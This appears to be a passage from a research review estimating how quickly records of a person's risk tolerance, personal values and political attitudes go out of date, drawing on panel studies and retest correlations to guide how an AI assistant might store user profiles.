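Bagaïni and colleagues collected 358 measures of risk preference from 33 panels with 579,114 respondents. They calculated 74,264 retest correlations over intervals of up to 20 years, separately for men and women and for each ten-year age group, and fitted the MASC model to them. Estimated reliability differs widely between the three kinds of measure.

| Kind of measure | Example | Reliability, with 95% interval | Range across areas of life |
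|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated propensity | How willing someone is to take risks in general | 0.61 (0.52 to 0.70) | 0.52 for work to 0.66 for recreation |
| Reported frequency | How often someone drank alcohol in the past week | 0.60 (0.42 to 0.78) | 0.18 for ethical risks to 0.91 for smoking |
| Choice tasks | How often someone picks the riskier of two lotteries | 0.25 (0.17 to 0.34) | 0.21 for insurance to 0.33 for investment |

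A choice task would give a retest correlation of only 0.25 even if nobody's attitude to risk ever changed. A researcher who treated that correlation as a measure of how stable risk attitudes are would wrongly conclude that they change almost completely between tests.

The exact values depend on how the data are analyzed. An earlier version of the analysis, in Bagaïni's 2023 doctoral dissertation, used 314 measures and a model that did not account for the number of items in each. It gave 0.51 for self-ratings, 0.47 for frequencies and 0.30 for choice tasks. Choice tasks had the lowest value by a wide margin in both versions. For comparison, the dissertation gives a reliability of 0.73 for personality questionnaires and 0.56 for questions about mood and emotion.

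Most of the self-ratings and frequency reports consist of one question, while most of the choice tasks include many choices. Measures with more items are usually more reliable, as Bagaïni and colleagues confirmed, which makes the poor result for choice tasks more surprising. They suggest that a tightly structured laboratory task may leave little room for personal tendencies, and that the result may partly reflect how well someone handles numbers. They also suggest that people rating their own willingness to take risks can draw on years of memories, whereas a task measures only what they do in one session.

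### How quickly risk tolerance changes

Bagaïni and colleagues graph the model's other two parameters, the changing share and its annual stability, but don't give numerical values. They describe both as similar across the three kinds of measure, with some change and some long-term stability. They also conclude that self-ratings and frequency reports are somewhat less stable on average than measures of personality and self-esteem. Values for those better-studied characteristics can therefore be used to calculate a rough range.

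If self-rated risk tolerance behaves like a personality trait, with a changing share of 0.3 that has an annual stability of 0.7, its true stability falls to 0.8 after three years and never falls to 0.5. A more pessimistic assumption is a changing share of 0.56, the highest that Anusic and Schimmack found for self-esteem, life satisfaction or mood. True stability then falls to 0.8 after 15 months and to 0.5 after six years. But Anusic and Schimmack also found that changes in well-being last longer than changes in personality. If the changing share is 0.56 but its annual stability is 0.9, true stability falls to 0.8 after four years and to 0.5 after 21.

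Better estimates would need longer studies. According to the dissertation, only about 40% of the samples included a retest after more than ten years, which is too few to show reliably where the curve levels off.

The stability of risk tolerance varies with age in much the same way as that of personality. Self-ratings are most stable in middle age, and reports of smoking, drinking and drug use follow a similar pattern. Choice tasks show no visible link between stability and age, perhaps because their measurement error is large enough to hide one. Stability hardly differs between men and women.

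The average appetite for risk also declines with age. In another study in the dissertation, the decline appeared in all seven areas of life examined and was steeper for recreation than for health. An investment or travel profile that someone made at 30 will probably overstate how much risk she wants at 60, even if she is still more adventurous than most people her age.

### Why the method can matter more than the date

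The time between tests explains little of why some retest correlations for risk are higher than others. Bagaïni and colleagues fitted a statistical model with all their information about the measures, respondents and panels, and it accounted for about half of the variation. The interval between tests contributed 6.8%. The area of life contributed 13.5% and the kind of measure 4.2%, together between two and three times as much as the interval. For choice tasks alone, the interval contributed 2.6%. The interval would contribute more if more of the data covered long intervals, because short intervals make little difference to the correlations.

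A self-rating that is a year or two old should be a better record of what it measures than a new choice task. The correlation between a record and a person's true preference today equals the square root of the measure's reliability, times true stability. This correlation is 0.50 for a new choice task and 0.78 for a new self-rating. The self-rating's correlation falls to 0.50 only when true stability has dropped to 0.64, which takes 22 years at Conley's rate for personality and about three years under the most pessimistic assumption above.

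An assistant that infers a user's attitude to risk from a single purchase or a few clicks may well get an unreliable measure, as a single choice task does. More observations help because random errors tend to cancel out. If the errors are independent, averaging five choice tasks with a reliability of 0.25 each gives a reliability of 0.63, about the same as one self-rating.

However, the different measures don't seem to capture the same thing. The average correlation across all pairs of measures was 0.17. Self-ratings correlated with each other at 0.41 on average, but with choice tasks at only 0.15 and with reported frequencies at 0.06. Measurement error explains part of this. Correcting for it would raise the correlation between self-ratings and choice tasks to about 0.38, which is still modest, and the correlation with reported frequencies to only 0.10. Bagaïni and colleagues likewise found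 that the reliability of the measures accounted for less than 1% of the variation in how well they agreed. People who say they like risk don't necessarily take risks, partly because behaviour also depends on opportunity, such as having a car to drive dangerously.

This weakens the case for storing a single risk-tolerance entry and inferring everything else from it. An accurate, recent answer to "do you like taking risks?" may be a poor guide to how the user drives or what she would choose in a lottery. Measures agreed more closely when they were of the same kind and covered the same area, so a system that gives financial advice should probably ask about financial risk directly.

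There is some evidence that people have a general attitude to risk, even though individual tests are noisy. The German science news service idw describes a study in which 1,507 adults aged 20 to 36 completed 39 tests of all three kinds in a day. The researchers calculated a general factor, a score for what the tests have in common, and it was stable when 109 of the participants repeated the tests six months later. But six months is a short time, and few users would complete 39 tests.

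Choice tasks can also be more reliable than the average suggests. *Measuring time and risk preferences* reports high reliability for two of them, with each person's results remarkably stable over several weeks. The estimates matched people's own reports of their financial decisions but had little relation to their decisions in most other areas. Careful design may therefore solve the problem of measurement error and still produce results that apply to only a narrow range of decisions.

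The same study is one of the few to cover time preference, which is how strongly someone prefers a reward now to a larger one later. Time preference was also stable over the study's few weeks, but calculating its half-life would require panels that last for years.

### Estimated ranges

The table combines the reported and calculated figures above. Its range for adult traits allows for both a constant rate and a curve that levels off. The time to 0.8 is more likely to be in the lower half of that range, based on the German panel. The half-life for traits recorded in the college years relies on the students followed to age 40 and on the 50-year study by Damian and colleagues. The row for risk tolerance is the least certain because its rates of change come from other characteristics. Choice tasks have no row because their main weakness is error, which is present from the first day.

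| Record | Annual stability | Half-life | Time to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, adults | 0.89 to 0.99 | 20 to 45 years | 2 to 11 years |
| Personality traits, college years | 0.91 to 0.94 | 20 to 50 years | 2 to 4 years |
| Self-rated risk tolerance, adults | 0.83 to 0.94 | 6 years to never | 1 to 4 years |

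## How long do personal values last?

A user who says that honesty matters more to her than success has given her assistant a rule for settling conflicts between the two. The assistant can apply it to situations she hasn't mentioned, such as a job application or a reference for a friend. Adults' values change slowly, and their true stability probably takes at least 25 years to fall to 0.5. The time it takes to fall to 0.8 is much less certain, with estimates from under one year to about 12, because answers about values contain so much random error that early change is hard to detect.

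### What psychologists mean by values

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz defined values in 1994 as "desirable trans-situational goals, varying in importance, that serve as guiding principles". "Trans-situational" means that values apply across situations, which distinguishes them from opinions and plans. Someone who values security, for example, wants it at work, at home and in foreign policy. Schwartz's theory, which most researchers in the field now use, has ten values in four groups. *Relations Among Higher Order Values Around the World* quotes his definition and reports that studies from many cultures support the theory.

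| Group | Values | Conflicts with |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction, stimulation, hedonism | Conservation |
| Conservation | Security, conformity, tradition | Openness to change |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement, power | Self-transcendence |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence (care for people close to you), universalism (care for everyone and for nature) | Self-enhancement |

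These conflicts also shape how values change. *The Structure of Value Change* reports four long-running studies in which compatible values moved in the same direction and conflicting values moved in opposite directions. So if a user starts to care more about security, an assistant should probably also check what it has stored about her interest in novelty.

*Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) describes Schwartz's two questionnaires. In the Schwartz Value Survey, people rate 57 terms from −1 (opposed to my values) to 7 (of supreme importance). The Portrait Value Questionnaire is easier for children. It describes imaginary people, such as a woman who thinks it important to be very successful, and respondents say how similar they are to each one. Most people rate nearly every value as important, so researchers often subtract a person's average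 rating from each score. The adjusted scores show which values matter more to that person than others, which an assistant needs to know when two values conflict.

An older questionnaire by the psychologist Milton Rokeach divides values into terminal and instrumental ones. Terminal values are states worth reaching, such as freedom or a world at peace. Instrumental values are ways of behaving, such as being polite or courageous. They are easy to confuse with instrumental goals, which a person wants only as a means to something else. A user's goal of saving for a teaching course lapses when she has paid for the course or dropped the plan, but her belief that people should be polite has no such end point. Evidence about how long instrumental values last therefore doesn't apply to instrumental goals.

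### Two half-lives from one panel

*Individual and generational value change in an adult population* followed 1,599 Dutch people, aged 16 to 84 at the start, who answered Rokeach's questions seven times between 2008 and 2020. The researchers combined the answers into scores for nine of Schwartz's ten values. The second column below averages the reported correlations for each interval, and the third gives the half-life, assuming that every change in the answers was a real change in values and not an error.

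| Years between answers | Average retest correlation | Half-life if there is no error (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 1.1 years |
| 2 | 0.535 | 2.2 years |
| 3 | 0.525 | 3.2 years |
| 12 | 0.441 | 10 years |

The half-life should not depend on how long the researchers waited, so the assumption of no error must be wrong. If values had a half-life of three years, the correlation after 12 years would be about 0.06, but it was 0.441.

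Comparing two intervals removes the effect of measurement error, as long as the error is equally large in both. The correlation was 0.525 over three years and 0.441 over 12, which is 84% as high after nine more years. This gives an annual stability of 0.981, so stability would fall to 0.8 after 11.5 years and to 0.5 after 36 years (its half-life). The implied reliability is 0.56. These values also predict correlations of 0.55 over one year and 0.535 over two, very close to the observed ones.

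The calculation also assumes that errors in different years were unrelated and that stability fell at a constant rate. Its result is sensitive to small changes in the correlations. The half-life would be 48 years if the 12-year correlation had been 0.02 higher, and 28 years if it had been 0.02 lower. The same method gives 26 years for benevolence and 56 for conformity, even though benevolence had the higher correlation at every interval. These differences in half-life between values are probably mostly noise.

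Another reason for caution is that the study included only the 24% of 2008 respondents who answered all seven times. They were older and slightly better educated than the rest, and people who stay in a survey for 12 years may well lead steadier lives.

### Early change or error?

The 36-year half-life estimate treats all stability lost before the first retest as measurement error, but some of that loss could be real change. For the seven values that the Dutch researchers measured with more than one question, internal consistency averaged 0.69. If that is the true reliability, stability was 0.78 after one year, 0.76 after three and 0.64 after 12. Stability then falls to 0.8 in less than one year, rather than more than 11. The half-life changes much less, from 36 years to about 25.

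The 0.69 is probably too high because it seems to describe the ratings before the researchers subtracted each person's average. Some people rate everything as important, which makes their answers agree with one another, and the subtraction removes that agreement.

A retest after a few weeks gives a better estimate of the error, since few people's values change much in that time. In *The Stability of Values and Value Systems*, a 1967 thesis supervised by Rokeach, Hollen had 210 American students rank 12 terminal and 12 instrumental values twice, seven weeks apart. The typical student's two rankings correlated at only 0.65 on both lists. Hollen points out that moving every value three places gives a correlation of 0.62. Adding short definitions to the values didn't help, and rankings of instrumental values became less consistent, perhaps because every item now sounded attractive.

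So much movement within two months suggests that most of the early loss in the Dutch panel was also measurement error. But some of it may have been real, temporary change, such as a student caring more about wisdom during exam week.

Hollen also reviews older research, which gives a rough check on the half-life. Kelly, who followed the engaged couples of the 1930s, retested 446 adults after 20 years with the Allport-Vernon test, which infers values from people's interests and preferences. Their scores correlated at around 0.50 with their original ones. A later version of the test had a retest correlation of 0.88 after two months. If that figure is a fair measure of reliability, the 20-year correlation corrected for measurement error is 0.57. At a constant rate of decay, the half-life would be 25 years, and the corrected correlation would fall to 0.8 after about eight years.

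Practice seems to reduce error. Another study in the review gave 30 students the same test seven times, a month apart. Retest correlations averaged 0.79 over the first four rounds and 0.93 over the last three. The students may have remembered their earlier answers, or they may have worked out what they thought. If the second explanation is right, the first record of someone's values is likely to be the least accurate.

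### The German panels and the effect of age

Smallenbroek and colleagues studied two German groups born in the 1960s and 1970s. In the first, 242 highly educated peace activists and sympathisers rated ten of Schwartz's values every three and a half years from 1999 to 2017. Correlations between one round and the next ranged from 0.48 to 0.69 and averaged 0.61. If the answers contained no error, the correlation would have a half-life of about five years.

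The study also reports how similar each person's scores were across all six rounds. The intraclass correlation was about 0.57, which is roughly the average correlation between all pairs of rounds, and those pairs are about eight years apart on average. The correlation therefore fell only from 0.61 to 0.57 as the average gap grew from three and a half years to eight, which implies a half-life of about 46 years. This estimate is very rough, but it agrees fairly well with the Dutch one despite coming from a different country and questionnaire.

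Smallenbroek and colleagues attribute around 45% of the variation in the activists' scores to change within individuals. That figure overstates how much the activists changed, because random error also makes a person's scores vary from round to round. Steady trends over time explained only about 3% to 6% of the variation.

The second group came from the German Socio-Economic Panel, which had two usable questions on each of the four groups of values, each with four possible answers. Correlations over gaps of about two to nine years ranged from 0.32 to 0.72, and their averages across the four groups of values varied clearly with age.

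| Average age at the two interviews | Gap | Average retest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 21 and 23 | 2 years | 0.45 |
| 26 and 35 | 9 years | 0.45 |
| 35 and 39 | 4 years | 0.58 |
| 42 and 46 | 4 years | 0.64 |

A record of personal values made at age 21 was as inaccurate after two years as one made at 26 was after nine. The interviews did not all involve the same people, so age may not explain all of the difference.

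The Dutch panel shows a similar pattern. Over 12 years, the average correlation was 0.34 for Millennials, who were about 21 at the start, and 0.465 for Baby Boomers, who were about 54. If reliability was 0.56 in both generations, the half-life is 17 years for the Millennials and 46 for the Baby Boomers. There were only 106 Millennials, so their figure is uncertain. In the oldest generation, the correlation was 0.40, lower than for the Baby Boomers. The researchers suggest that awareness of death may change what people value, or that some older respondents may have found the questions harder to understand, which would be measurement error rather than a change in values.

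Values can be fairly stable even before adulthood. *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence* followed 465 high-school students for three years from age 15 and found medium to high stability in how they ranked against one another.

Average values also shift with age. Between the ages of about 21 and 45, people in the German Socio-Economic Panel came to care more about conservation and less about openness to change, which fell by about 0.7 of a standard deviation. An old record will therefore tend to overstate how much a middle-aged user wants novelty. In the Dutch panel, however, no generation changed its view of hedonism over the 12 years, although younger generations cared about it more than older ones. Each person's record therefore stayed accurate on average, but a record of the whole population would go out of date as younger people replaced older ones.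 A survey taken at one time would have wrongly suggested that people lose interest in pleasure as they age.

### Do the most important values last longer?

An assistant could store only the two or three values that matter most to its user, and some evidence suggests that these are the steadiest. *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits* (Lake, Bardi and colleagues, 2024) measured 20 values in 2,875 Australian adults twice, two years apart. Participants saw 21 sets of five values and chose the most and least important in each set. The researchers calculated quantile correlations, which estimate how closely earlier and later scores are related at a chosen level of importance.

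| Measure | Average for values | Average for traits |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retest correlation over two years | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Quantile correlation at the 80th percentile | 0.77 | 0.74 |

The average quantile correlation for values was only about 0.35 at the 20th percentile. The contrast was especially large for power over resources, which had a correlation of 0.92 among people who cared about it a great deal and 0.25 among those who cared little. Traits showed no such rise and were usually steadiest near the middle of the scale. Lake and colleagues suggest that people act on a value more often when it is important to them, and that acting on it strengthens it.

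This pattern does not carry over directly to a list of someone's top values, for two reasons. First, the percentiles compare people with one another, so a user at the 80th percentile for power cares about it more than most people do but may still care more about most other values. Second, the pattern did not hold for benevolence and security, the most important values in the sample overall. At the 80th percentile, their quantile correlations were only 0.50 to 0.58. Many people's lists of top values would consist largely of these two values.

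The scoring may also exaggerate the pattern. Scores ran from 0.25 to 4, with a neutral score of 1 for a value that someone chose as most important and as least important equally often. The scale therefore has four times as much room above the neutral score as below it. Quantile correlations depend on the distances between scores, so here they would tend to rise with importance even if every level were equally stable. However, Lake and colleagues report similar patterns in checks that also used ordinary rating scales, so the scoring probably doesn't explain the whole pattern.

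Hollen's rankings are a more direct test of the idea. Over seven weeks, the terminal value a student had ranked first typically moved about half a place, the value in sixth place moved two and a half places, and the value in last place moved only a third of a place. The first and last values moved less partly because they could move in only one direction. Religious salvation was also by far the steadiest item.

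A snapshot of only the user's top one or two values would probably be more accurate than a full ranking, and it would be worth adding the value the user cares about least. It is harder to say whether such a snapshot would also stay accurate for longer, because seven weeks is too short to show lasting change, and Lake and colleagues had only two rounds with which to separate change from error.

### One person's order of priorities

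The Dutch study also measured profile stability, the correlation between each person's rankings of the nine values in 2008 and 2020. The median was 0.70. At that level, about three out of four pairs of values keep their order, so a 12-year-old record would usually still show which of two conflicting values a person ranks higher.

A quarter of participants had a profile stability above 0.84, and another quarter were below 0.47. A few had almost reversed their rankings. Median stability was 0.51 for Millennials and 0.72 for Baby Boomers.

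As with personality profiles, part of the 0.70 comes from values most people share, since nearly everyone puts benevolence above power. Judging by the panel's averages and the spread around them, the profiles of two strangers would correlate at roughly 0.3 to 0.4. A user's own record from 12 years earlier is still a much better guide to their values than another person's record.

Much of the mismatch between the 2008 and 2020 rankings probably comes from people answering inconsistently rather than from their values changing. The rankings by Hollen's students differed about as much after seven weeks as those by the Dutch adults did after 12 years. The two groups did different tasks, but the comparison suggests that an assistant could gain more from asking carefully the first time than from asking again every year.

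*Rank-Order Consistency and Profile Stability of Self- and Informant-Reports of Personal Values* found that reports of people's values by those who know them were no less stable over three years than people's own reports, both in how individuals compared with others and in the order of each individual's values. This makes it less likely that values look steady only because people keep describing themselves in the same way. It doesn't rule that out, since a friend can also keep describing someone in the same way after they have changed.

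### Are values less stable than traits?

The Australian retest correlations, 0.55 for values and 0.75 for traits, may differ because values were measured less reliably, not because they change faster. Each trait score came from four questions, while each value score came from choices about a single item. If true stability over two years was 0.90 for both, reliabilities of 0.61 for values and 0.83 for traits would produce these correlations. Both reliabilities are plausible, and 0.61 matches the reliability of self-rated risk tolerance.

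Studies with more similar measures find a smaller gap. In *Ethics-Relevant Values in Adulthood*, Thalmayer, Saucier and colleagues (2019) surveyed American adults four times at yearly intervals, starting with 864 people.

| Retest correlations | Over one year | Over three years |
|---|---|---|
| Eight scales of values | 0.69 to 0.82 | 0.54 to 0.75 |
| Six personality traits | 0.76 to 0.88 | 0.68 to 0.84 |

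Materialism, the steadiest of the values, fell from 0.82 to 0.75. At a constant rate, it would fall to 0.8 of its starting level in five years and to half in 16. Honesty, the least steady trait, fell from 0.76 to 0.68, which gives a half-life of 12 years. Extraversion fell from 0.88 to 0.84, which gives a half-life of 30 years. Once error is removed, the values and traits overlap in stability. These half-lives are probably too short, because they extend the losses of the first three years indefinitely.

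*Stability and change in values* (Jin, 2010), a meta-analysis of long-running studies, concludes that values are more stable than traits and about as stable as vocational interests. It groups values as intrinsic, extrinsic, social and status, categories researchers normally use to describe what people want from a job, and a 2012 journal meta-analysis by Jin and Rounds is titled *Stability and change in work values*. The result may therefore not apply to broad values such as benevolence or security.

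There is no good evidence that values go out of date sooner than traits, but a single answer about values seems less accurate from the start than one about traits.

### Estimated ranges

The lower half-life for adults comes from Kelly's 20-year retest, and the upper one allows for error in the Dutch 12-year correlation. True stability did not fall as low as 0.5 in either study, and there may be no half-life if part of a person's values is permanent. The shortest times for stability to fall to 0.8 are based on a reliability of 0.69 for the Dutch questionnaire. That figure is probably too high, so the true time for adults is more likely to be several years than a few months. The figures for people in their early twenties are based on the 106 Dutch Millennials.

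| Record | Annual stability | Half-life | Time to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values, adults | 0.78 to 0.98 | 25 to 50 years | Under 1 to 12 years |
| Values, people in their early twenties | 0.96 or less | 12 to 17 years | 5 years or less |

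## How long do social and political attitudes last?

Adults' social and political attitudes seem to last about as long as their traits and values, and many may never reach a half-life. But people answer questions about their attitudes so inconsistently that a single answer is an unreliable record even when it is new. A user who told her assistant two years ago that she supports a higher fuel tax might well give a different answer today, and might return to her first answer in another two years.

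### Converse's puzzle

In the late 1950s, researchers interviewed the same American voters three times, about two years apart. The political scientist Philip Converse reported in 1964 that only about 13 people in 20 took the same side on a typical policy question in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if they had answered by tossing a coin. People's first answers predicted their third answers just as well as their second answers did. If voters had been changing their minds as often as they changed their answers, answers four years apart should have differed much more than answers two years apart.

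The same thing happens in newer data. The General Social Survey, a large American survey, interviewed three groups of adults three times each between 2006 and 2014, about two years apart. Vaisey and Keskintürk (2024), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Using Panel Data*, count every combination of answers to two of its yes-or-no questions, which lets us calculate how answers changed over both intervals.

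| Question | Changed answer over two years | Changed answer over four years | Retest correlation over two years | Retest correlation over four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should abortion be legal for any reason? | 18%, then 17% | 19% | 0.63, then 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Should marijuana be legal? | 15%, then 16% | 18% | 0.69, then 0.67 | 0.65 |

After four years, 19% of people gave a different answer about abortion than they had at first. If every new answer had been a lasting change of mind, the figure would have been about 29%.

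Converse's explanation was that many people have no opinion on many issues and answer more or less at random, while others hold firm views that never change. This fitted the answers almost perfectly for one question, which asked whether government or private business should provide things like housing and electricity. It fitted the other questions less well, probably because a few people really had changed their minds.

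Freeder, Lenz and Turney, in *The Importance of Knowing “What Goes with What”*, describe the dispute that followed. Christopher Achen argued in 1975 that people have stable opinions but give varying answers because the questions are vaguely worded. John Zaller argued in 1992 that people hold conflicting thoughts on an issue and answer based on whichever come to mind during the interview. A user might support the fuel tax after reading about floods and oppose it after filling her tank.

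The three accounts differ on whether people have firm opinions for an assistant to record, but in all three, most changes in people's answers don't last.

### Two models of change

Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, turn the question of lasting change into a test. They compare two models. In the settled dispositions model, each person has a fixed baseline, U, and the answer at any time t is that baseline plus some temporary influence, v:

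y(t) = U + v(t)

In the active updating model, each answer starts from the previous one, so whatever moved the person last time stays in the total:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + v(t)

Suppose the user rates the fuel tax 4 out of 5 in the first interview and 2 in the second. Under active updating, the best prediction for the third interview is 2, because her first answer no longer matters. Under settled dispositions, it is 3, the average, because both answers are equally good evidence of her baseline. A person with a fixed baseline can still give very different answers each time if the temporary influences are strong.

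Kiley and Vaisey combine the two models in one equation:

predicted y3 = α + φβ × y2 + (1 − φ)β × y1

Here α is a constant, and β measures how well the earlier answers predict the third, from 0 if people answer at random to 1 if they are perfectly consistent. The important number is φ, the weight on the second answer relative to the first. It should be 0.5 if attitudes are settled, and it moves towards 1 as lasting change becomes more common.

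### The test on 183 questions

They applied this to 183 General Social Survey questions about behaviour and opinions. They found no evidence of lasting change in the answers to 75 of them. Most of the rest had a φ only slightly above 0.5.

Kiley and Vaisey illustrate the size of the change with a question about abortion after rape, for which φ was 0.62, higher than for three-quarters of the questions. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. In the third, 147 of them kept the new answer and 110 went back to the old one. If nobody had really changed, about half (129) should have kept the new answer, so Kiley and Vaisey count the excess of about 18 as lasting changes, less than 1% of the sample.

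That is probably too few. If the 110 who went back were only wavering, about 110 of those who kept the new answer probably were too, which leaves 37 lasting changes, or 1.6% of the sample. Kiley and Vaisey estimate that fewer than 1% of people made a lasting change on most questions, and no more than 5% on any. Those figures would roughly double too, but would still be small for a two-year period.

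More seriously, four years is too short to detect slow decay. Suppose an attitude has an annual stability of 0.98, Conley's figure for personality, and the question has a reliability of 0.65. Then φ would be only 0.54, and in a sample of 2,250 people the test would usually classify the attitude as settled, even though its half-life would be 34 years. The results therefore rule out rapid change for most attitudes, but they can't show that an attitude will last a lifetime.

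The same caution applies to Vaisey and Kiley (2021), *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*. They retested the same questions with a method that makes fuller use of all three answers, and analysed the survey's three groups separately, for 536 tests in total. The results favoured the settled model in 71% of tests and active updating in 16%, and were inconclusive in the rest. This is stronger support for settled dispositions than in the first study, but splitting the sample into three makes lasting change harder to detect.

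*Methodological Aspects of Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture* (Silber, Struminskaya and colleagues, 2021) found the same pattern among about 400 Germans, with lasting change on only four of 47 items. But the interviews were just two or three months apart, so the study had little chance of finding more.

### Which attitudes do change for good?

Some of the exceptions involve behaviour that other people or physical objects help to sustain. In the 2021 study, only three items showed active updating in all three groups: reading a newspaper, going to a bar and having a gun at home. A gun stays in the house until someone gets rid of it. Churchgoing also changed in lasting ways, as did party identification, which people reported very consistently. Whether people called themselves liberal or conservative, by contrast, was settled by age 30. Kiley and Vaisey suggest that joining a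 group or publicly switching parties makes a change last in a way that a private change of opinion can't.

Answers to all six questions about gay rights also showed lasting change, at a time when leading politicians were publicly changing their positions. Views on gender roles, civil liberties and whether most people can be trusted were among the most settled.

Other answers changed because the question had come to refer to something else. Confidence in the executive branch of the federal government had the highest φ of all. When people answered twice under President Bush and then once under President Obama, their first two answers barely predicted the third (β was 0.10). When all three interviews took place under Obama, β was 0.65. A record of this kind can become useless on the day a new president takes office, so it has no gradual half-life. Similarly, if the government doubles the fuel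 tax, the user who supported a "higher" one may stop wanting it raised, even though her view of what the tax should be hasn't changed.

Younger and older adults differed fairly clearly in how much they changed on only 22 of the 108 questions with some lasting change. People up to about 30 changed more on 14 of these, and older people changed more on the other eight. One of the eight was whether ageing parents should live with their children, where older people may have changed more because the issue had begun to affect them.

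### What longer panels show

Lersch (2023) argued in *Change in personal culture over the life course* that studies lasting only a few years had missed much of the change in people's attitudes. Other researchers had found that attitudes shift after major life transitions, which are rare in any four-year period. Lersch used six panel studies from five countries, some decades long, with 428 measures of attitudes, values and similar characteristics. He modelled each person as drifting in a straight line from a starting point, with yearly fluctuations around that line.

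This model was the best fit for 297 of the 428 measures. The settled dispositions model was the best fit for 112, the active updating model was the best fit for none, and the rest were inconclusive. Lersch concludes that people keep changing in lasting ways throughout their lives, but that these changes are small compared with the stable differences between people. The analysis doesn't measure the transitions directly, so it is better evidence that people change than of what causes the change.

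The disagreement is partly about how large a shift must be to count as change. Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues point out in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* that the people in Lersch's panels moved by only about 0.07 standard deviations on average over ten years. They therefore measured how much people change rather than whether they change. Their data cover 609 items from seven surveys in five countries, including the surveys used by Lersch and by Kiley and Vaisey.

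For each item, they divided the variation in people's answers into three parts: stable differences between people, each person's drift over time, and fluctuation, which includes error.

| Part of the variation in answers | Typical share |
|---|---|
| Stable differences between people | 55% to 70% |
| Drift over time | 3% to 8% |
| Fluctuation and error | 22% to 37% |

With fluctuation excluded, drift made up 9.4% of the remaining variation for the median item and at most 26% for any item. Its share was above 20% for about 6% of items, mostly ones about particular leaders or parties, life satisfaction and people's finances. A newer version of the study, with 610 items, also concludes that change is common but explains little of the variation.

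Even a 9% share can mean a noticeable loss of accuracy in a record. In the General Social Survey, the median share was 6.9%, and most people answered three times over four years. If their opinions moved in straight lines, in directions unrelated to their average positions, a 6.9% share implies a true stability of about 0.80 between the first and last interviews. Neuroticism had lost about as much stability after four years in the German panel.

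The real loss is probably smaller, because a line fitted to three answers treats some random variation as a trend. *Incremental Predictive Gain from Change*, a conference paper from August 2026, avoids this problem by testing how well a model predicts answers that were not used to fit it. On several questions from a long-running British panel, accounting for drift in people's answers improved the predictions only slightly.

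These averages could come from many people changing a little or a few changing a lot. Vaisey and Keskintürk tried to find out which happened with attitudes to marijuana by simulating 2,100 combinations of how many people changed, how far and in which direction. In the simulation that best matched the real answers, a quarter of people moved about 0.9 standard deviations towards legalisation, and the other good matches were similar. If that is right, most records of this attitude were still accurate after four years, but a substantial minority were well out of date.

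### One answer or several?

The two models call for different records. If attitudes are settled, a four-year-old answer is as accurate as a new one, but neither is very accurate alone. An assistant would do better to average several answers, because the temporary influences partly cancel out. If attitudes update and the questions are free of error, the assistant needs only the latest answer, which starts to become less accurate immediately.

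Answers to real questions contain error, so the difference is smaller. The next table assumes a reliability of 0.65, roughly that of the abortion question. For active updating, it assumes an annual stability of 0.97, close to the rate for marijuana. Each figure is the correlation between the record and the person's underlying opinion at the time. The three answers are two years apart, the last given on the day the record is complete.

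| Record | When new | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, settled attitude | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Average of three, settled attitude | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| One answer, updating attitude | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Average of three, updating attitude | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.48 |

Averaging helps in both cases. Even for the updating attitude, the three-answer record is as accurate after three years as a single new answer. So an assistant that overwrites its profile whenever the user says something different probably discards useful information. Vaisey and Kiley advise researchers to assume that a changed answer is temporary. An assistant could reasonably assume the same unless the question now refers to something else or the user has done something that will make the change last, such as joining a party.

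The assistant could collect several answers without waiting years. Kiley and Vaisey found that combining related questions into one scale made people's positions more consistent but did not alter the estimate of lasting change. Three or four questions about fuel, cars and taxes would give a better record than one, provided the user's opinions on them are related.

Averaging someone's opinion over time leaves out temporary changes, which can still affect what they do that week. A user who is briefly furious about fuel prices may want different news from the assistant than you would predict from her long-run average.

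### Strong and weak attitudes

Freeder and colleagues tested whether unstable answers come from vague questions or from weak opinions. If vague questions are the cause, everyone's answers should be about equally unstable. The researchers used an American survey that asked the same people in 1972 and 1976 about four economic issues, such as taxes on the rich and guaranteed jobs, and also asked where the presidential candidates stood.

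Averaging the four issues raised the four-year correlation from 0.43 for a single question to 0.61. General political knowledge made only a modest difference, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.67. Knowing the candidates' positions made a large difference. The correlation was 0.88 among people who placed the candidates correctly relative to each other on all four issues in both years, and 0.36 among those who did so on none.

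Freeder and colleagues conclude that most of the instability is in the opinions themselves, and that only 20% to 40% of Americans hold stable views on many policy issues. Across their surveys, people who knew the parties' positions had more stable views, but mainly if they agreed with their own party. They may have copied their party's positions, or they may have learned where the parties stand because they already cared about the issue. Correlations are also higher when people's true opinions are further apart, so informed people could look more stable simply because they disagree more with one another. But the results were similar with other measures of stability.

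The informed group's correlation of 0.88 implies a half-life of about 22 years if opinions change at a constant rate, even when every inconsistency is counted as a real change of mind. The same calculation gives less than three years for the uninformed group, but that figure is probably meaningless because people who make up an answer each time have no opinion that could go out of date.

Moral conviction is another sign of a lasting attitude. Luttrell and Togans (2021) ran five studies covering 19 topics and found that attitudes were more stable when people saw the topic as a matter of right and wrong. This held after controlling for how certain people were, how much they knew and how important they thought the topic was, although the effect varied by topic. If the user supports the fuel tax because she thinks polluting is wrong, her answer should last longer than if she just finds the tax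 sensible.

Asking people how sure they are of an opinion may help less in predicting whether it will last. Luttrell, Petty and Briñol note in *The Interactive Effects of Ambivalence and Certainty on Political Opinion Stability* that earlier research gives only mixed support for the idea that either certainty or ambivalence (having both positive and negative feelings about something) predicts stability.

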